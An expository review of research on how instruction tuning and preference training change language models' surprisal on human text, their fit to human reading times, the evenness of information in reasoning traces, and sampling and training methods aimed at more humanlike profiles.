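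*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds a similar trend for predictions of human behaviour. Base models predicted it better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, though the average effects were small (0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models). Across generations of Qwen, the base models improved while the gap between base and tuned versions grew.

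A model's average log loss can also rise while its predictions of some kinds of text improve. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and by nearly 3 for an OLMo model after DPO. Yet the tuned models were better at predicting conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions, such as "have a word with" someone. The base Llama was better at predicting source credits and archival formatting, and the base OLMo was better at predicting particular names. Tuning seems to have made these models better at predicting some kinds of human text and worse at predicting others.

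### Has the model forgotten, or only changed its bets?

Log loss can rise without any forgetting, as in the earlier example of sharpening. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the temperature of base models from 1 to 0.7, log loss rose by about 0.3 bits per token for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, about half the rise in Seed-OSS after tuning. The models lost no information, because setting the temperature back to 1 restores every probability.

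But tuning does not act like a lower temperature on all text. On their own output, the RLHF models that Li and colleagues tested gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both their own output and human text. The researchers also counted the tokens with a probability above one in 100 million at each position. Tuned models had far fewer such tokens than base models on their own output but slightly more on human text, so by this measure they were slightly less certain there than base models.

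Uniform sharpening would have reduced the count on human text too. For example, squaring a probability of one in 100,000 takes it well below the threshold. So the extra confidence depends on context and appears mainly when the model continues text like its own. But the count is a crude measure of uncertainty, since tokens near that threshold almost never occur. A model could have more of these unlikely tokens and still put more probability on its most likely token.

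A ranking test removes the effect of temperature, because temperature doesn't change the order of the candidate tokens. Li and colleagues had base Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat predict the last word of narrative passages from LAMBADA, where that word depends on the whole passage. They counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one.

| | Right on the first guess | Average wrong guesses |
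|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.4% → 56.7% | 7.62 → 9.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.6% → 66.5% | 6.18 → 8.64 |

Sharpening each token's probabilities can't cause this decline. In the larger model, however, the first guess was right almost as often as before tuning, and the decline was mostly in lower-ranked guesses. Rankings can also worsen without the model forgetting anything. Preference training acts on whole answers, and as the earlier example of "Sure" and "Well" showed, it can raise one opening above another even if the model still has all the same continuations.

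Kang and colleagues' description of a base model gives a more exact version of reweighting. They treat the model as a mixture of possible writers. In simplified form, the probability of a continuation $u$ after a context $c$ is

$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\,p(u \mid c, z)$$

where $z$ is a kind of writer. Tuning could change only the weights $p(z \mid c)$ and leave the predictions for each writer intact. Suppose a casual forum user would begin a reply with "nah" 20 percent of the time and an assistant 0.1 percent of the time. A base model that gives the forum user a weight of 0.9 assigns "nah" a surprisal of 2.5 bits. If tuning cuts that weight to 0.05, the surprisal rises to 6.5 bits, although the model predicts forum users exactly as well as before once it has identified one.

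A change in the starting weights can raise a text's total surprisal by only a limited amount, because a proper mixture shifts its weights towards the writer who fits as the text continues. Here the limit is $\log_2(0.9/0.05)$, or 4.2 bits, however long the text is. In Seed-OSS, the rise is about 600 bits over a 1,024-token text, which a change in the starting weights alone can't plausibly explain. Either the tuned model's predictions for individual writers also became worse, or the model adjusts less to the preceding text. Kang and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that tuning makes a model's personality largely independent of context.

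That calculation doesn't show whether the tuned model has lost the ability to predict human text or has only acquired a default that it could drop. It does suggest a simple measurement of how the gap changes with position in the text, which none of these studies reports. If tuning had mainly changed the probabilities the model initially assigns to different kinds of writer, nearly all of the extra surprisal would come in the opening tokens.

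### Does retraining bring the ability back?

Li and colleagues tested whether tuned models could recover this ability by training both the base and the tuned models further on each of the study's text collections. The tuned models still had higher perplexity than the base models, even on instructions and chats. The researchers conclude only that recovery is "not *trivial*", and say that determining whether the tuned models retain the ability was beyond the scope of their study.

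Their comparison also sets a higher bar for the tuned models than the question requires, because the base models received the extra training too and improved. A tuned model could regain all the predictive ability it had lost and still score below the retrained base model. A test of recovery should compare the retrained tuned model with the original base model, on kinds of text that the retraining did not include. Otherwise, an improvement might come from learning the style of one collection. A gap after one fixed amount of training also doesn't show whether more training would close it.

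Other evidence suggests that any loss is easy to reverse. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) measured how compression changed when researchers trained tuned models further. The models tended to keep the patterns of pretraining and forget those of alignment, and this tendency grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The proposed reason is that pretraining uses far more data than tuning, so later training disturbs the effects of pretraining less. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), light retraining also brought a tuned OpenAI model back towards base-like text "with some error". Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error because the base version isn't public.

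These results don't directly contradict Li and colleagues. A tuned model may quickly return most of the way to its pretrained behaviour but take much longer to close the small remaining gap. It could also drift back towards that behaviour and still be permanently worse at predicting rare names or unusual formats.

### Is the knowledge still inside?

Li and colleagues come closest to looking for the information itself with their hidden-state probes, the linear predictors of later tokens described earlier. The probes used layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, with 100,000 tokens from each of two text collections. The researchers tested each model's states on its own text and on the other model's text. The base model's states predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's states predicted the base model's text.

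They suggest that the tuned model may contain only a subset of the base model's information. But the tuned model's text is easier for any model to predict, so the swap favours the base model's states. Probing both models on the same human text would remove that advantage. If the tuned model's states predicted the next human word as well as the base model's did, the tuned model would still contain the information, even though its output didn't reflect it.

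A result from Kang and colleagues suggests that tuned models keep some of this knowledge. They took conversations in which people arranged restaurants, hotels and outings, and labelled each user message by its function, such as asking for something or giving information. They then measured how far each model's mix of messages was from the human mix, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.18 for both tuned Qwen3 14B and the base version of Mistral Small. When Mistral wrote several candidate messages and Qwen3 chose one, the distance fell to 0.09. So Qwen3 was better at choosing a humanlike type of message than at producing one. Its prompt for choosing included a description of the user and an instruction to reason about the candidates, which may account for part of the improvement.

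Higher log loss cannot show that a tuned model has lost knowledge of the world, because most of a text's surprisal comes from choices of topic, wording and style that facts don't determine. Li and colleagues themselves note that RLHF models do very well on complex tasks, which they would not do if they had lost their knowledge of how things work.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could take a model family with public checkpoints, such as Olmo 3, and score the same human documents with the base and tuned versions, both as plain text and in chat format with a request to continue the document. If the gap between the versions closed in chat format, the missing format was the cause. They could then fit the best temperature for each model to remove any uniform sharpening. Finally, they could retrain the tuned model on increasing amounts of general text and test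 it on other kinds of text. If a few thousand documents closed the gap, the model must have already had the ability, since that is too little text to teach it to a new model. If the gap closed only about as fast as an untuned model with the same log loss improves, forgetting would be the better explanation.

### Are tuned models worse at predicting readers?

So far, we have compared models with what people write. Readers also form expectations, and a scorer's surprisal is useful in psychology only if it tracks those expectations. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* uses 26 models, seven of them tuned, to predict reading times for newspaper editorials and short stories. Fit again means how much surprisal improves a statistical model of reading times. The table shows four comparisons from the paper.

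| | Perplexity, base → tuned | Fit to reading times, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, editorials | 76.4 → 153.5 | 10.33 → 8.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, stories | 45.2 → 63.7 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
| Falcon 7B, editorials | 97.9 → 131.5 | 9.08 → 11.18 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5, stories | 44.8 → 38.2 | 6.45 → 5.30 |

The direct comparisons gave mixed results. Tuning improved the fit of surprisal in 8 of 14 cases, including all four for Falcon, but improved the fit of two kinds of entropy in only 7 of 20. Falcon's tuning was supervised, while the tuned Llama models and one of the GPT-3.5 models had been trained with RLHF, so the researchers suspect that RLHF does more harm than supervised tuning. They note that the model families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

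The more consistent result is that tuned models fit reading times worse than base models with equal perplexity in 32 of 34 tests. Among base models, those with higher perplexity usually fit reading times better, so a model whose perplexity rises should fit them better too. Tuning raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on the stories, but its fit improved only a little, to 7.07. GPT-2 XL and the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT, two base models with about the same perplexity on those stories as the tuned Llama, scored 10.94 and 11.66.

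The result held when the researchers told the tuned models to predict the next word. Some prompts improved the fit, especially those based on the idea that people process sentences only roughly, but small base models still fit better.

Metaphors provide a different test, because a novel metaphor, such as "the arrested water", should surprise people more than a conventional one, such as "to attack an argument". *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter et al., 2026) tests whether models' surprisal reflects this difference. It uses 15,155 metaphorical words from real texts, with crowd-sourced novelty ratings and dictionary-based labels. It also uses two smaller sets of sentences, one written by linguists and one by GPT-4o, in which the same words appear in conventional and novel metaphors.

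Their main measure is the chance that a random novel metaphor has a higher surprisal than a random conventional one, minus the chance of the reverse. It is 0 if surprisal doesn't help tell the two kinds apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The table shows how much tuning changed this measure, in hundredths.

| | Real texts, ratings | Real texts, dictionary | Linguists' sentences | GPT-4o's sentences |
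|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | +4.0 | +1.5 | +0.4 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | +4.0 | +2.4 | −5.8 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.6 | +0.6 | −2.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −1.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.7 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −3.9 | −3.1 | −3.7 | −14.0 |

Tuning helped in 9 of 24 cases, most of them Llama models on real texts. Even in those cases, the smallest GPT-2 did better than any tuned Llama. Momen and colleagues gave the tuned models no prompt or chat format, which might explain some of the losses.

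Within each family, larger models matched the novelty labels less well on real texts and generally better on constructed sentences. Momen and colleagues think that novelty ratings for real texts partly reflect how rare a word is, and that larger models predict rare words less like people do. The constructed sentences hold the word constant, so the model has to distinguish the meanings. Like switching to a smaller model, tuning Llama mostly improved the match on real texts and worsened it on constructed sentences. Tuning the two larger Qwen models worsened the match on both.

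These results are hard to explain if worse log loss and worse fit to people are the same failure. Log loss depends only on the average surprisal, while fit to reading times depends on whether surprisal is higher for the words that slow readers down. Suppose readers spend 210, 230, 250 and 230 milliseconds on four words:

| | Surprisals (bits) | Log loss | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
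| Model E | 1, 3, 5, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Model F | 2, 4, 6, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Model G | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Model F predicts the text worse than model E but fits the readers equally well, because adding one bit to every word's surprisal doesn't change which words are hard. Model G predicts the text best but doesn't fit the readers at all. Better prediction didn't always mean better fit in real models either. Falcon's perplexity rose with tuning but its fit improved, while GPT-3.5 had lower perplexity than GPT-3 but a worse fit.

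The remedies may differ too. Retraining a tuned model on human text should lower its log loss, but if it succeeds completely, it produces a large base model again, with knowledge of names and rare words that few readers have.

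## Is the departure a legitimate way of communicating?

Children's stories carry less information per token than modern poems do, and nobody counts that against the stories. A similar defence is open to tuned models:

1. The information patterns of human text come from human purposes and from the limits of human speakers and readers.
2. Tuned models write for other purposes or other audiences, and without some of those limits.
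3. Text from a tuned model can therefore have a different profile without being worse.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that the profile need not be a defect. It could still be one, and the premises may hold for only some kinds of text.

### Whose limits shape human text?

Human language is affected both by speakers' limits in finding words in time and by listeners' and readers' limits in taking them in. A language model doesn't share the speaker's limits, but most of its readers are human. There is therefore reason for its text to follow the human use of optional "that" if the word helps readers, but not if speakers add it only to gain time.

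Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) tried to separate the speaker's perspective from the listener's in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*. They took 309 sentences from recorded telephone conversations, cut each one after its main verb, and had GPT-4o write other endings. Some paraphrased the original ending, and others were only plausible. The paraphrases represent the speaker's options, because a speaker already knows what to convey. The wider set of plausible endings represents the listener's uncertainty about what the speaker will say. They computed surprisal with GPT-2. The table shows how often the speaker's real ending had the lowest value on each measure.

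| | Lowest among the paraphrases | Lowest among all plausible endings |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| Squared step from word to word | 34.1% | 16.2% |
| Variance of surprisal | 24.1% | 19.3% |
| Number of words | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| Expected by chance | 16.5% | 7.2% |

Once the message is fixed, people tend to choose its most predictable wording, and evenness predicts their choice less well. Utting and colleagues model the probability of choosing an ending $a$ as

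$$P(a) \propto e^{-\alpha C(a)}$$

where $C(a)$ is the cost of the ending and $\alpha$ is how much cost matters to the speaker. If the cost is surprisal, then $C(a) = -\log p(a)$ and the formula becomes $P(a) \propto p(a)^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ above 1, this has the same form as the sharpening that typicality bias produces among equally useful answers. A model that favours the likeliest wording of a fixed message would then be doing something that speakers do too.

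The experiment may exaggerate the human preference. The speaker had already used the most natural wording of each sentence, and GPT-4o had to write at least ten different paraphrases of it, which probably pushed the paraphrases towards rarer phrasing. The result also applies only to wording. The people in those conversations wanted to say different things, while a tuned model's answers to one prompt often share content as well as phrasing.

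Human patterns also depend on how much context the two sides share. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* found that when the scorer had the pictures and the earlier text, information became more even as an illustrated story went on, quickly at first and then slowly. Someone who types a question to a chatbot shares only a few lines of text with it, so even a person in the chatbot's place would probably spread information differently from a novelist.

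### Does a writer have to predict itself?

Li and colleagues give a reason why tuned models might need to be able to predict their own outputs. An agent (a system that acts towards a goal) can plan only if it can predict its own later actions. This is difficult for a language model that samples one token at a time, because the value of an opening depends on tokens that the model has not yet sampled.

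Suppose a model can begin an answer with "There are three reasons" or "There are several reasons". The specific opening makes a better answer, worth 1 point against 0.8, but it is worth nothing unless exactly three reasons follow. If the model goes on to give exactly three 60 percent of the time, the specific opening is worth 0.6 on average and the vague one is the better choice. If it does so 95 percent of the time, the specific opening wins. In simplified form, Li and colleagues' general point is

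$$\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s') \;\le\; \max_{s'} V(s')$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $s'$ is a possible next state with value $V(s')$, and $P$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to $s'$. The left side is the average value of the possible outcomes, which can't exceed the value of the best one. An agent that fully controls its next state therefore does at least as well as one whose next state depends partly on chance.

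Longer texts are more likely to derail. If each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of derailing the text, a text of $\ell$ tokens derails with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{\ell}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is about 10 percent for 100 tokens and 63 percent for 1,000. Li and colleagues think the risk is higher than this because errors accumulate, and they expect tuned models to keep relying on anchor spans. They also argue that better training methods won't fully remove the trade-off between acting and predicting for a model of fixed size.

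This is a good argument for settling on a plan and a much weaker one for settling on words. A lecturer can know the three points of a talk without knowing the sentences. If a text determines its plan, its entropy divides into two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{plan}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{plan})$$

Coherence requires a writer to choose a plan early and keep to it, but the plan can differ each time, and so can much of the wording. A model could use its opening words to pick one of eight equally good plans and then follow it to the end. The choice would add 3 bits, or 0.03 bits per token in a 100-token answer. Independent answers would still differ even if the rest of each answer were as predictable as Li and colleagues want.

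Self-prediction can therefore explain why a model's options narrow once an answer is under way. It doesn't explain why the first word is often nearly certain, or why most of a hundred separate answers contain the same ten-token string. Raters' preferences and narrow training examples better explain both. Text that its writer can predict may also still surprise its reader, as the vocabulary of coding agents does.

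### Text without a listener

Many tuned models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, studied these reasoning traces as text that has no listener. They split each trace into steps at its blank lines and took the average entropy of each step's $M_i$ tokens as its information density:

$$ID_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{t=1}^{M_i} H_t$$

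They then rescaled the densities in each trace to run from 0 to 1. Their global measure is the variance of the rescaled values. Their local measure counts sudden jumps, which are changes between neighbouring steps more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change.

The tests used three open reasoning models and seven benchmarks: four sets of mathematics problems, a graduate-level science exam and two parts of the American law school admission test. Each model wrote five traces per question. The researchers kept the trace that scored highest or lowest on a measure and checked its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

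| | Average of all traces | Locally smoothest | Locally roughest | Globally most uneven | Globally most even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40 | 53 | 27 | 52 | 33 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33 | 39 | 36 | 37 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 69 | 63 | 70 | 66 |

Gwak and colleagues conclude that good traces are smooth from step to step but uneven overall. In a typical correct trace, entropy fluctuates at first, settles, and then falls almost to zero as the model reaches its answer. Incorrect traces stay flat and noisy, with occasional spikes.

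Local smoothness is a more reliable predictor than global unevenness. Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the smoothest traces beat the roughest in 16 and tied in two. The most uneven traces beat the most even ones in 13 and lost in five, all in mathematics. The shorter first version of the study, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), instead reported that global unevenness was the strong predictor and that local smoothness had mixed effects.

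The rescaling also gives "uneven" an unusual meaning. A trace whose entropy falls steadily from 0.31 to 0.30 nats gets the same variance as one that falls steadily from 3 nats to zero. A 20-step trace that is flat except for one huge spike gets a variance of 0.05, while a steady decline over 20 steps gets 0.09, so the spiky trace counts as more even. The global result may mostly mean that successful traces converge gradually. That would partly resemble human conversation, where information per word also falls as the conversation goes on.

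*InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same convergence in a different setup. Five models processed worked solutions to mathematics problems from four datasets in which people had marked the first wrong step. Entropy generally fell further and ended lower in the correct solutions, although the decline was weaker for two Qwen models on two of the datasets. The change in entropy at any single step gave almost no indication of whether that step was right.

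It is less clear whether the pattern depends on training. *The Density of Thought* (Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports that correct solutions are more even than wrong ones in ordinary instruction-tuned models and less even in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But it defines the difference as the variance of correct solutions minus that of wrong ones, and gives +0.020 and +0.013 for the two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Positive values mean correct solutions were less even in both models, so either the signs or the conclusion must be wrong. With only 60 problems, the differences could be noise anyway.

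Gwak and colleagues argue that reasoning traces differ from human language because they have no listener. In their view, people spread information evenly to make listening easier, while a trace can follow the course of the computation. They tested this by telling two of the models to explain their reasoning to a listener. Sudden jumps became 29 percent rarer in one model and 18 percent rarer in the other, as we might expect if the explanation is right. Global variance should also have fallen, but it rose by 6 and 11 percent.

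Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points in both models, even though the traces had become smoother locally and more uneven globally, a profile associated with correct answers. The profile looks like a result of a solution going well, and imposing it does not seem to help.

### Do readers want predictable text?

Answers, unlike private reasoning, have human readers. Defending the departure as legitimate in answers therefore requires evidence that the tuned model's information-rate pattern helps those readers, or at least doesn't harm them.

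Sui tested whether more surprising fiction is better fiction. A reward model trained on experts' preferences in creative writing scored passages of 150 to 400 words, each consisting of a story so far and one further sentence, written either by the author or by a language model. Passages whose last sentence had higher surprisal tended to score higher, but the average rank correlation was only 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' sentences. For human sentences in the *New Yorker* stories, the correlation was 0.02. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in ranks.

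In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, quality rose with surprisal up to a point and then fell. For human sentences, the peak was about two standard deviations above the mean. Few sentences are that surprising, so its position depends on a small part of the data. The curve also explained less than 1 percent more of the variation than a straight line did. Sui reads the peak as a sign that good writing is unpredictable without being incoherent, which may well be true, but the peak is weak evidence for it.

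The design could also hide a larger effect, because the judge scored the whole passage while surprisal was measured only on the last sentence, usually about a tenth of the passage or less. Conversely, a reward model may have learned to score unusual words highly whether or not they improve a sentence. Sui acknowledges that human experts should repeat the test.

By contrast, raters who compare assistants' answers favour the more typical of two equally correct answers. That is some evidence that predictable text serves them, since people usually have a reason for what they prefer. But they see only one pair at a time. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer one opening for a wedding toast to another. A model trained to win such comparisons will learn to use that opening every time, and most raters would choose it each time. A guest at ten weddings will then hear it ten times. How good the opening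 is depends partly on what else the guest has heard, which no single comparison includes.

Raters can also mistake ease for quality, and someone who is paid to compare two explanations doesn't have to use either of them afterwards.

Readers may not prefer a base model's variety, since Cheng and colleagues' results on semantic diversity suggest that some of it adds little meaning. People could compare whole sets of answers, such as ten toasts from each of two models, and choose the set they prefer. If they still chose the more predictable set, the raters' preference would be much better evidence.

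### What would make the tuned profile legitimate?

A general defence of "the AI style" is hard to test, but four narrower questions are not:

| Test | What would count in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Does the profile help comprehension or the task? | Readers understand more or read faster, or the model solves more problems |
| Does it vary with audience and genre? | The profile differs between an answer for a child and one for a specialist, or between a report and a story |
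| Can the model leave it on request? | Asking for another style moves the profile to that style |
| Does it resemble what people do in the same role? | The profile is close to that of people who do the same job |

Whether the departure is legitimate depends mostly on whether it helps the reader, so an information-rate profile can be legitimate even if no person has ever written that way. Resemblance to human writing is weaker evidence of legitimacy, since people in a given job may write badly. But a style that a writer can't drop is a limitation, even if it suits most occasions.

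#### A factual answer

Predictability is easiest to defend for factual questions. If two people ask for the boiling point of ethanol, neither loses anything when both get the same sentence. On multiple-choice exam questions, where the facts leave little choice of words, tuning barely changed the branching factor. Some departures from human habit may even be improvements. GPT-4 tends to open medical answers with "Yes" or "No", and someone with a yes-or-no question is probably glad to get the answer first.

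Rare word pairs, stacked nouns and missing function words are harder to defend. They can make an answer harder to follow, and no study has shown that they help anyone except perhaps specialists who share the vocabulary. A good explainer would also adjust them to the reader, but a model that tends to drop "that" regardless of who is reading doesn't. Asking for another style only partly works. GPT-4o kept its usual constructions even when Reinhart and colleagues asked it to match a human text.

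Writers of reference works and staff who answer questions for a living have the roles most similar to a tuned model's. Encyclopedias are formulaic too, so the gap between human and model text might be small in this setting. The comparison between Wikipedia and Grokipedia comes closest to testing this, and the machine-written articles were somewhat more regular.

#### A short story

Stories serve a different purpose. Sui draws on literary theorists such as Wolfgang Iser, who held that gaps in a text draw readers into constructing its meaning. On that view, a story that always continues as expected fails, however clear it is. Surprisal per token is only a rough measure of this. As Sui points out, it doesn't distinguish a fruitful ambiguity from a merely unlikely word, and suspense depends more on events than on single tokens, so a plainly worded story can still have a shocking plot.

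If the tuned profile were an adaptation to assistant work, it should fade when the model continues fiction. It doesn't seem to, since Sui found about the same gap in stories as in essays. Human novelists do the same job under the same conditions, so there is no difference in role to justify the gap in fiction, as there might be for factual answers.

Some readers want predictable stories. A parent at bedtime may be happy with a familiar plot in familiar words, and people have good reason to write children's stories with a low information rate. A legitimate way of communicating would include that register among others, but much of the fiction from tuned models seems to use the same register whoever the story is for.

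#### A reasoning trace

A reasoning trace that nobody reads isn't communication, so the only fair test of it is whether it leads to the right answer. Interfering with the trace can make the model get fewer answers right. When Kalhan and colleagues told a small Qwen model to reason in compact symbolic notation, it solved 30 of 60 problems instead of 36, although that difference is small enough to be chance.

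But users read reasoning traces, and developers use people and weaker models to check them for mistakes or misbehaviour. That is why *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates traces partly by whether a weaker model can continue a half-finished one.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps models with what helps people. They trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about which events overlapped in time, and raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the best results in three of the four. They also had 100 people, 25 for each kind of reasoning, rate it on a five-point scale. The raw traces scored 3.46 for whether readers understood the reasoning and 4.65 for mental demand, while short summaries of the same traces scored 4.55 and 2.87. The summaries were under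 100 words, so length alone may explain much of the difference in ratings. Gwak and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reasoning people can interpret is also easier for models to learn, which is close to the opposite of what it found.

Readable text may not be enough for a reader who wants to check the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step mattered to the final answer and tested whether this could be inferred from the wording. The wording was a reasonably good guide in incorrect responses but hardly any help in correct ones. A separate summary can make a trace easier to read, but it may not show which steps produced the answer.

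The closest human counterpart is thinking aloud. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, asked GPT-4.1 to continue the spoken thoughts of ten students solving chemistry problems. The students spoke in fragments, but after one had said only "Two atoms", the model produced a tidy solution to the whole problem. Its continuations stayed much closer to the preceding text than the students' own did, and giving it more context about the problem widened the gap. The prompt told the model to act as a novice but did not describe how novices talk, so a more detailed prompt might have worked better. The study also doesn't show what a reasoning model's own traces are like, because the model was imitating a student.

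Data for a direct comparison exist. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from 236 people working on 30 problems, and 15 models solved the same problems.

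## Can training or decoding bring the profile closer to the human one?

Developers can change a model's information profile by changing how it picks each token or by training it further. The main methods have different targets, and only one of them uses data from readers:

| Method | What it tries to match |
|---|---|
| Temperature and truncation | No human statistic; users pick the settings by trial |
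| Locally typical sampling | Surprisal close to the entropy at each position |
| UID-based preference training | Small jumps between neighbouring tokens, with a wide range overall |
| Fine-tuning on reading times | How long readers look at each word |
| Entropy calibration | The same mean surprisal for the model's text as for human text |

### Picking tokens differently

Lowering the temperature makes text more stable and less varied. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. The sampler looks for probabilities $q$ that favour tokens the model scores highly but keep some spread. If entropy measures the spread, the sampler maximises

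$$\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) + \tau H(q)$$

The solution is $q(v) \propto p(v)^{1/\tau}$, the usual temperature formula. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes and the sampler always takes the most likely token.

Truncation instead removes the tail of the distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. This prevents the rare bad choice that can derail a base model, but it gives every excluded token a probability of zero, so a human passage containing even one such token has infinite log loss.

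Unlike those two methods, the one Meister, Pimentel and colleagues proposed in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) aims at a human pattern. They observed that a model's most likely texts are often dull or repetitive. The most likely outcome of a random process can be very untypical of it. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 20 flips is all heads, but it comes up less than once in a thousand tries. Meister and colleagues suggest that people tend to choose words whose surprisal is close to the entropy at that point, so that each word carries about as much information as expected.

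To enforce this, the sampler computes each token's distance from the entropy:

$$d(v) = \left|\,H_t + \log p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\right|$$

Locally typical sampling measures the distance between each token's surprisal and the entropy of the distribution. It keeps the tokens with the smallest distances until their probabilities add up to a threshold, and samples from those. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each. The entropy is 2.85 bits, the most likely token has a surprisal of 1.74 bits, and the others have 3.32 bits each. With a threshold of 0.7, the sampler keeps the seven less likely tokens and drops the most likely one, which top-p sampling always keeps. When one token has nearly all the probability, both methods keep it.

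The method is only loosely related to uniform information density (UID). It keeps surprisal close to entropy, but entropy can vary widely from one position to the next.

As evidence for their hypothesis, Meister and colleagues show that in human text, the difference between surprisal and entropy clusters around zero. If a model predicts people accurately, this difference averages zero whatever people prefer, so only the narrowness of the cluster could show a preference for typical words.

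They tested the method on stories by GPT-2 and news summaries by BART, another model from 2019, after fine-tuning each model for its task. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the story results. MAUVE is an automatic measure of how similar two collections of text are, with a maximum of 1.

| | Perplexity to the writing model | MAUVE | Repetition | Human rating |
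|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 16.3 | – | 0.28 | 4.12 |
| 30 likeliest tokens | 7.1 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 4.13 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 11.7 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 4.13 |
| Locally typical, 0.95 | 11.6 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 4.13 |
| Locally typical, 0.2 | 14.3 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 4.15 |

The standard error of each rating is 0.02, so raters saw almost no difference between the methods, or between them and the human stories. Typical sampling with a threshold of 0.2 came closest to human perplexity but had the lowest MAUVE score, which shows that a method can bring one statistic close to the human value while making the text less like human text overall.

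### Do people rate even replies higher?

Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023), in *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, measured how evenly replies in conversation spread information. A fine-tuned GPT-2 generated replies to 7,500 dialogues between strangers with assigned personalities, using 13 sampling settings. Human replies were less even than those from any setting, with a higher variance of surprisal. Settings that let the model choose from more tokens came closer to the human pattern.

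Raters then judged 776 replies on whether they were related to the conversation, moved it forward and were interesting. Evenness had almost no overall correlation with any of the three ratings (between −0.04 and 0.03). Since variance tends to rise with average surprisal, Venkatraman and colleagues also compared replies within narrow bands of average surprisal. Less even replies tended to get better ratings in the lowest band and the highest ones. The researchers conclude that uneven replies may help where a model's text is unusually predictable or unpredictable.

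That conclusion rests on little data, with only 12 to 24 replies in each of the bands at the extremes. Seven of the 36 correlations were significant, where chance would produce about two, but three of the seven were weak correlations in the middle bands. Still, the result counts against making replies more even in the hope that people will like them better.

These early experiments used small models without preference training. Newer comparisons of samplers include tuned models. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) tests a new method against five others on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Mistral, at temperatures from 1 to 2, but the five do not include typical sampling.

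Samplers may also help less with tuned models, because they can only reweight the probabilities they receive. If a tuned model gives one token a probability of 99 percent, both locally typical sampling and top-p sampling keep that token. If there is only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers that probability to 91 percent and raises the entropy from 0.08 to 0.44 bits. But the extra probability goes to the token the model ranked second, which may not be what people would have written.

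### Rewarding an even profile

Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, build evenness into preference training. Their method, UIDPO, is a variant of SimPO, which itself simplifies DPO. SimPO takes pairs of answers and trains the model to give the preferred one a higher average log probability per token. UIDPO keeps the pairs but replaces the average with two measures of shape. With $s_t$ for the surprisal of token $t$, $\mu$ for the mean and $T$ for the length, these are

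$$U_{\text{global}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t-\mu)^2}, \qquad U_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\left|s_t - 2s_{t+1} + s_{t+2}\right|$$

The first is the standard deviation over the whole answer. The second is the average second-order difference, or how sharply the profile bends at each token. It is zero for a flat profile and also for one that rises or falls steadily. The reward is

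$$r = \beta\left[\alpha\,U_{\text{global}} - (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{local}}\right]$$

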